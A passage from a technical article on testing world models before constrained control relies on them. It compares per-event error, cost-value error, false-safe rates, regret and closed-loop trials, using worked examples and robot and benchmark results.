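A decision-aware model may have a large δ by design. The model with the frozen lamp misplaces half the probability at every step, so with ε = 1 its safe horizon is 2.4. The corridor example has a horizon of 10, so the theorem gives no guarantee, even though the model gives the right value to every policy that ignores the lamp. The safe horizon is a sufficient condition, so a model can still work perfectly for one task whose horizon exceeds it. But this is assured only for the reward and policies the model was built for. The definition of exploitation also depends on the reward, so a model that ranks policies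 correctly for R − 5C may misrank them for R − 10C.

Even a correct ranking is not enough for a budget, as in the case of the model that underestimates every cost by 20%.

### Keeping some general knowledge

Mixed losses, like those of TD-MPC2 and Newt, add a prediction term to the decision-aware terms. This term keeps information that the current task doesn't use, but performance is sensitive to how the terms are weighted. *Adaptive World Models* (2024) studied agents whose objective changes during their lifetime, and found that a heavier weight on the reward loss worsened both the model's reconstruction of observations and the agent's performance. Sharma and colleagues report that an earlier method, which maximised likelihood while requiring a high return on one reward, failed on rewards very different from that one.

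The prediction term weights states by how often they occur, which is a flaw for safety. A mixed loss should help when the new task depends on something common and visible, such as the position of a large object, but it protects much less when the new constraint depends on a rare event. A designer who expects such a constraint can add cost and cost-value terms for several plausible hazards in advance, as Vakalis in effect did with the extra targets.

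Another compromise is to keep a general model and add a correction for the current task. After a change, the designer discards the correction and fits another, and the general model still gives a first estimate. *D-JEPA* (2026) similarly concentrates the extra training near the point where the choice of action changes, and keeps the predictive structure elsewhere. Its tests with altered lighting, colour and blur used new starting positions but the same kinds of alteration as in the fitting, so they provide little evidence about unforeseen changes. A correction also can't use information that the general model's latent lacks, and it needs examples close to the new limit, where data are often scarce.

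The simplest option is to retrain the model at each change, and a purely value-equivalent model has to be retrained when the cost function is new. Retraining is less practical when λ changes, because a Lagrangian algorithm may adjust it after every episode. Keeping separate reward and cost terms avoids most of this retraining.

Retraining also comes late, because the data come from the old policy and the planner is already using a new one. MuZero's early models were wrong about its later policies for this reason. Control engineers handled the same delay by limiting how much each new controller could differ from the last, and a fallback policy like SOOPER's offers protection in the meantime. The model's estimate of a new policy's cost is an extrapolation until the agent has run that policy, so it is safer to change the policy in small steps and measure the real cost after each one.

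## How should a model be tested before constrained control relies on it?

Average prediction error does not show whether a planner that uses the model will stay within its cost budget. The five measurements below are better indicators, ordered from least to most effort.

| Test | What it measures | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Critical-event error | Prediction error in listed dangerous situations | Logged data that contain those situations |
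| Cost-value error | Gap between the predicted and true cost of a policy or plan | True costs for a set of policies or plans |
| False-safe rate | Share of unsafe plans that the model predicts to be within budget | True costs for many plans, including unsafe ones |
| Regret | Reward lost by following the model's choice | True outcomes of every plan on offer |
| Closed-loop trial | Reward, cost and violations of the whole system | Real runs, or runs in a trusted simulator |

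The cheap tests can rule out a bad model early, but only the last one runs the system that people will actually use.

### Error on listed events

Testers can list the events that might decide a constraint, such as a wet road or a first contact, and compute a separate error for each event k:

E_k = (1/n_k) Σ ‖ŝ′ᵢ − s′ᵢ‖², summed over the n_k logged transitions in which the event occurs.

In the braking example, model A has an error of 225 on wet roads and 0 on dry roads, while model B has an error of 0 on wet roads and 9 on dry roads. Separating the errors makes model A's fault obvious, even though its average error of 4.5 was lower than model B's. A separate error for picking up the key would also have shown that the gridworld network never learned that event, which Wang and colleagues' decision-relevant error did not reveal.

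*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, recommends reporting test results for contacts, near-collisions and encounters with other agents separately from those for normal operation. It also recommends reporting the calibration of predicted probabilities separately for these cases, because good average calibration can hide severe overconfidence about rare hazards.

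This test can only cover events that someone has thought of and that the log contains. Testers can use the model to help find others. Hansen and Wang computed three warning signals from their video model without labels. One is how much the predicted next latent varies when the model generates it several times from the same past and action. Across 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.8 in magnitude with the quality of the predicted video. Testers can use such signals to decide where to look for errors, but not to tell whether an error there would change a cost.

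### Tracking the arm and losing the object

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a robot benchmark from October, shows the value of separate scores. It contains 335 recorded episodes of real manipulation by two kinds of robot and by human hands. The tasks were picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Each video model received the opening camera image and the recorded actions, and had to predict the rest of the episode. In the episodes that people controlled, about 40% of attempts failed, so a model that always predicted success would score badly.

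The table shows results for one robot, the AgiBot G2, on a scale from 0 to 100. The position score measures how closely the arm and the objects follow their real paths. For the outcome score, a vision-language model checks statements such as "the green cup is grasped by the gripper" against the predicted image at the end of each attempt.

| Model | Position, first 30 s | Position, full episode | Outcome, first 30 s | Outcome, full episode |
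|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 81.4 | 73.5 | 72.5 | 60.3 |
| Cosmos 3 | 67.4 | 25.3 | 53.1 | 33.4 |
| Ctrl-World | 57.1 | 29.4 | 51.2 | 38.3 |
| IRASim | 54.0 | 37.6 | 55.6 | 42.1 |
| DreamDojo | 54.0 | 18.1 | 53.3 | 38.0 |

Over the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 followed positions clearly better than the three models below it, but its outcome score was no better than theirs. The separate position scores for the arm and the handled objects show why. Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm and 45.4 for the objects, and IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. Every model in the benchmark tracked the arm better than the objects. The recorded actions largely determine where the arm goes, but an object's path depends on contact, which the model has to predict.

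In one example, the real gripper missed the fruit, but the model showed a successful grasp. In another, the predicted arm followed the real one closely, with a position score of 80.8, but the model showed a drawer still open after the robot had closed it. A planner with a constraint on dropped or crushed objects needs accurate predictions of what happens to the objects, and these models get that wrong.

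The outcome score is not a safety measure, because it treats a failure shown as a success the same as a success shown as a failure, and the tasks have no constraint cost. GE-Sim 2.0 also had an advantage because its developers had pretrained it on an earlier robot from the same family. On the other robot, its lead over the next-best model in the overall score shrank from about 20 points to 7.

### Error in predicted cost

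A planner with a budget compares each plan's predicted cost with that budget, so the next test checks the predicted costs directly. Suppose the planner has 100 plans to choose from and a cost budget of 1. The more dangerous plans are also faster and earn more reward. Both models predict the rewards correctly.

| Number of plans | Reward | True cost | Model A's predicted cost | Model B's predicted cost |
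|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 10 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 12 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

The cost-value error is the average gap between predicted and true cost,

(1/N) Σ | Ĵ_C(πᵢ) − J_C(πᵢ) |, over the N plans or policies in the test.

Model A has a lower mean absolute error in predicted cost than model B (0.05 versus 0.3), but A underestimates the cost of every unsafe plan, while B overestimates the cost of every plan. Averaging max(0, J_C − Ĵ_C), which counts overestimates as zero, gives 0.05 for A and 0 for B.

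The average also hides what the planner does with the errors. Using model A, it picks a plan with a reward of 10 because the predicted cost of 0.7 is within budget. The true cost is 1.2, so the error on the chosen plan is 0.5, ten times the average. Yu and colleagues define this kind of gap for reward and call it the exploitability gap. The version for cost is

J_C(π̂) − Ĵ_C(π̂), where π̂ is the policy or plan that the planner chose using the model.

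Yu and colleagues looked for such measurements in about forty works on policy learning, policy evaluation and synthetic data. They sorted the published metrics into eight levels, from whether a video looks realistic (L0) to whether using the model improves decisions (L7). Most works reported how closely predictions matched recorded futures (L1), final task success (L7), or both. About a dozen checked whether the model ranked fixed policies correctly (L6), and essentially none reported an exploitability gap.

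They suggest testing a model on four groups of policies: those that collected the data, fixed policies of varying strength, policies that behave differently from the data, and policies optimised inside the model. The last group matters most for a constraint budget because optimisation selects for model errors that make a policy look better than it is.

Measuring true costs takes many runs when harm is rare. The policy described earlier spends one run in every 100 inside the forbidden zone, at a cost of 100. A test of 100 runs has a 37% chance of including no such run. The measured cost would then be zero, and a model that predicted no cost would appear perfect.

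### How often does an unsafe plan pass?

A plan's predicted cost is either within the budget or over it, and so is its actual cost, which gives four possible results. Each entry is the number of plans in the example with that result.

| | Predicted cost within budget | Predicted cost over budget |
|---|---|---|
| **True cost within budget** | Correctly accepted: A 90, B 80 | False unsafe: A 0, B 10 |
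| **True cost over budget** | False safe: A 6, B 0 | Correctly rejected: A 4, B 10 |

The false-safe rate is the share of unsafe plans that pass:

false-safe rate = false safe / (false safe + correctly rejected).

The false-safe rate, the share of unsafe plans that the model would accept, is 60% for model A and 0% for model B, even though A has the lower mean error. The false-unsafe rate, the share of safe plans that the model would reject, is 0% for A and 11% for B. Testers need both rates because a model that rejected every plan would have a false-safe rate of zero but be useless.

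Both rates depend on the threshold, so a fair comparison should also consider what a simple correction would achieve. Subtracting 0.2 from all of model B's predictions would classify all 100 plans correctly. No single correction would do this for model A, because it predicts a lower cost for six unsafe plans than for ten safe ones. A safety margin of just over 0.3 would make A reject the false-safe plans, but also the ten plans with a true cost of 0.8, which B rejects now.

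The choice of test plans matters as much as the threshold. Of the 96 plans that model A accepts, only 6 are unsafe, so testing a randomly chosen accepted plan would reveal a problem about 6% of the time. But the planner picks the accepted plan with the highest reward, which is always one of those six. The test set should therefore include plans that the planner proposes.

The test set should also contain many unsafe plans. Model B accepted none of 10 unsafe plans as safe, but with so few plans its true false-safe rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With n unsafe plans and no mistakes, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 independent unsafe plans.

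Carrying out 300 unsafe plans on a real machine is risky, so testers can run them in an accurate simulator, in a controlled area, or with harmless substitutes such as foam obstacles. Wang, Zhang and colleagues add that the reference simulator must not share the approximations of the model under test, because both could then miss the same hazard.

Published thresholds for decision-making benchmarks may be far too loose for constrained control. Yu and colleagues give an illustrative threshold for tabletop tasks, under which a model passes if its predicted success probabilities differ from the observed frequencies by at most 0.15 on average. An error that large would make a prediction useless to a planner that has to keep the probability of a collision below 1%.

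### Regret under a fixed planner

Regret measures how much worse the chosen plan is than the best one available. Reka's *WorldModelGym* (2026), a benchmark from an AI company, turns this into a multiple-choice test with more than 100 tasks, including Atari games and simulated robot arms. For each question, Reka has already run five action sequences in the real environment, four similar ones and one random one. The world model simulates all five, and a fixed rule picks the one with the highest predicted reward. The score is

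normalised regret = (R_best − R_picked) / (R_best − R_random),

where each R is a true total reward. A score of 0 means that the model found the best sequence, and 1 means that it did no better than the random one.

In one question, a robot arm has to press a button, and the five sequences earn 620, 272, 265, 211 and 33. The four similar sequences all bring the gripper near the button, but only one presses it properly. A model that picks the second-best sequence has a regret of (620 − 272)/(620 − 33) = 0.59. Every model uses the same planner, which needs only five simulated sequences per question, so the test takes little compute and its results are easy to compare.

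A model can get the ranking right by luck or despite large errors, so Reka also scores the accuracy of the predicted rewards. For a cost budget, that second score would be essential, because a plan can exceed the budget even when the ranking is correct.

WorldModelGym scores only reward, so regret would favour the dangerous model, A, if applied unchanged to the 100 plans. The best plan within budget earns 8. Model A leads to a plan that earns 10, and its unnormalised regret is 8 − 10 = −2 because that plan breaks the budget. Model B leads to a plan that earns 5, for a regret of 3. A safety test should therefore report how often the chosen plan exceeds the budget, and compute regret only for choices that stay within it. Model A would then fail on the first measure, and model B would have a regret of 3, which the correction of 0.2 removes.

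Both kinds of result apply only to the plans the planner proposes. If all of those plans are unsafe, ranking them perfectly doesn't help, even when a safe manoeuvre exists.

### What closed-loop trials add

A closed-loop trial, in which the planner acts, sees what happens and plans again, exposes problems that a fixed set of recordings cannot. Self-driving researchers met this issue early because they usually score predictions of other road users by the average distance between the predicted and recorded paths. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that this score tracks driving performance poorly. One cause is that recorded cars cannot react. In traffic, a prediction changes how the self-driving car moves, and other drivers respond to that movement. The earlier pedestrian experiment suggested the same.

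Video models have the same problem. *World-in-World* showed this by scoring how well agents performed when they acted on the models' predictions. Yu and colleagues cite a similar result from WorldArena, where ranking models by video quality gave a different order from ranking them by usefulness.

In a more detailed comparison, Hansen and Wang fine-tuned their model with different kinds of data from 20 tasks, 10 of which were new to the model, and then used it to plan. The table covers the 10 new tasks. The middle column compares the predicted video with a baseline that repeats the last real frame, so a negative number means the prediction was worse than assuming no change. The control score runs from 0 to 1, and random actions score 0.118.

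| Fine-tuning data | Gain over repeating a frame (dB) | Control score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| Runs in which the agent did nothing | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Expert runs | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Runs chosen by a warning signal | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All sources | +4.0 | 0.390 |

Among the fine-tuned models, those with lower video error mostly scored higher on control. But the model without fine-tuning scored higher than two of them despite its much higher video error. Choosing by video error alone would have replaced it with a model trained on idle runs, which did little better than random actions. Hansen and Wang ran only three episodes per task, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

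### The case against closed-loop trials

A closed-loop score measures the whole system. Yu and colleagues note that it depends on the reward model, the optimiser and the planning horizon as well as the world model. The score can therefore be low because the planner is weak, even when the model is good, or high because a fallback controller compensates for the model's errors.

Training can also hide a model's errors. In an earlier version of WorldModelGym, Reka argued that an agent trained inside a model learns to avoid the places where the model is wrong. The agent's return then stays high even though the model is unreliable, and a new planner or constraint could send the agent into those places. That version tested the model with a policy trained in advance, which acted in the real environment but saw only the model's predicted images. The score was the share of its normal return that the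 policy kept. Such a policy has not learned to avoid the model's errors, but the test covers the model only around that policy's behaviour.

The scores are also noisy, since the same model can score very differently from one planning seed to the next. This noise is a much bigger problem when harm is rare. If 3,000 runs pass without a violation, testers can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below 0.1%. But those runs have a 74% chance of missing an event that occurs once in 10,000 runs, so a system that fails every time the event happens could still pass.

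Staging the event is far more efficient. If the system handles it correctly in 30 staged runs, its failure rate in that event is below about 10%. Since the event occurs in one run in 10,000, it would then cause at most about one violation in 100,000 runs. This limit depends on testers knowing the event's frequency and on the staged event resembling the real one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend combining targeted stress tests with estimates that account for the events' true frequencies.

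Running the closed loop inside the model would be less expensive, and some evidence supports it. *WorldGym* (2026) ran several robot policies in a video model and found that their simulated success rates correlated highly with their real ones. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) paired more than 324,000 simulated runs with real robot executions to study what makes a model reliable for this purpose. A high correlation helps in choosing between policies but, like a correct ranking, doesn't certify that a policy will stay within a budget. The tested policies were also fixed in advance, whereas a planner searches for plans that exploit the model's errors.

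Yu and colleagues suggest a minimum set of tests on a real robot. On a handful of tasks, testers reset the scene and try different actions from the same starting point. They compare predicted and real success for three to five policies of clearly different strength, then run the plans that the model rates highest to see whether they work. For constrained control, testers would also record the cost of each run and set up the hazards deliberately. They can also use the measured errors to set safety margins, as ReCORS does.

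### Safety-specific tests

In their survey, Wang, Zhang and colleagues found no established protocol for comparing a model's ranking of candidate plans, including hazardous ones, with independently checked outcomes. Methods such as SafeDreamer include a safety cost in planning, but this doesn't test whether the model ranks plans correctly. The survey proposes a protocol in which testers start from the same state, evaluate a fixed set of plans both in the model and in an independent simulator or controlled testbed, and report regret, false-safe and false-unsafe results, and the number of hazardous plans among those the model ranks highest. Wang, Zhang and colleagues have not yet tried this protocol.

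Existing safety benchmarks mostly measure behaviour. SafeBench stages dangerous driving scenarios, and Safety-Gymnasium scores agents on reward and cost. Such benchmarks test a world model only if the experimenters also record what it predicted and which plans it led the agent to reject. Without those records, they can't tell whether the model, the planner or a slow brake caused a collision.

Benchmark results are also hard to compare. A violation rate may count violations per episode, per kilometre or per contact, and two benchmarks may define a near miss differently. Wang, Zhang and colleagues ask for raw counts, the amount of exposure and confidence intervals. They also ask for task success, because a robot that stops whenever it is unsure will have few collisions but finish little work.

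The widest gap in testing is that most studies test only one version of a model. An update can change the model's predictions, its ranking of plans and the right thresholds for its warning signals all at once. The survey recommends rerunning a fixed set of old cases together with newly discovered hazards, and setting the pass criteria before anyone sees the results.
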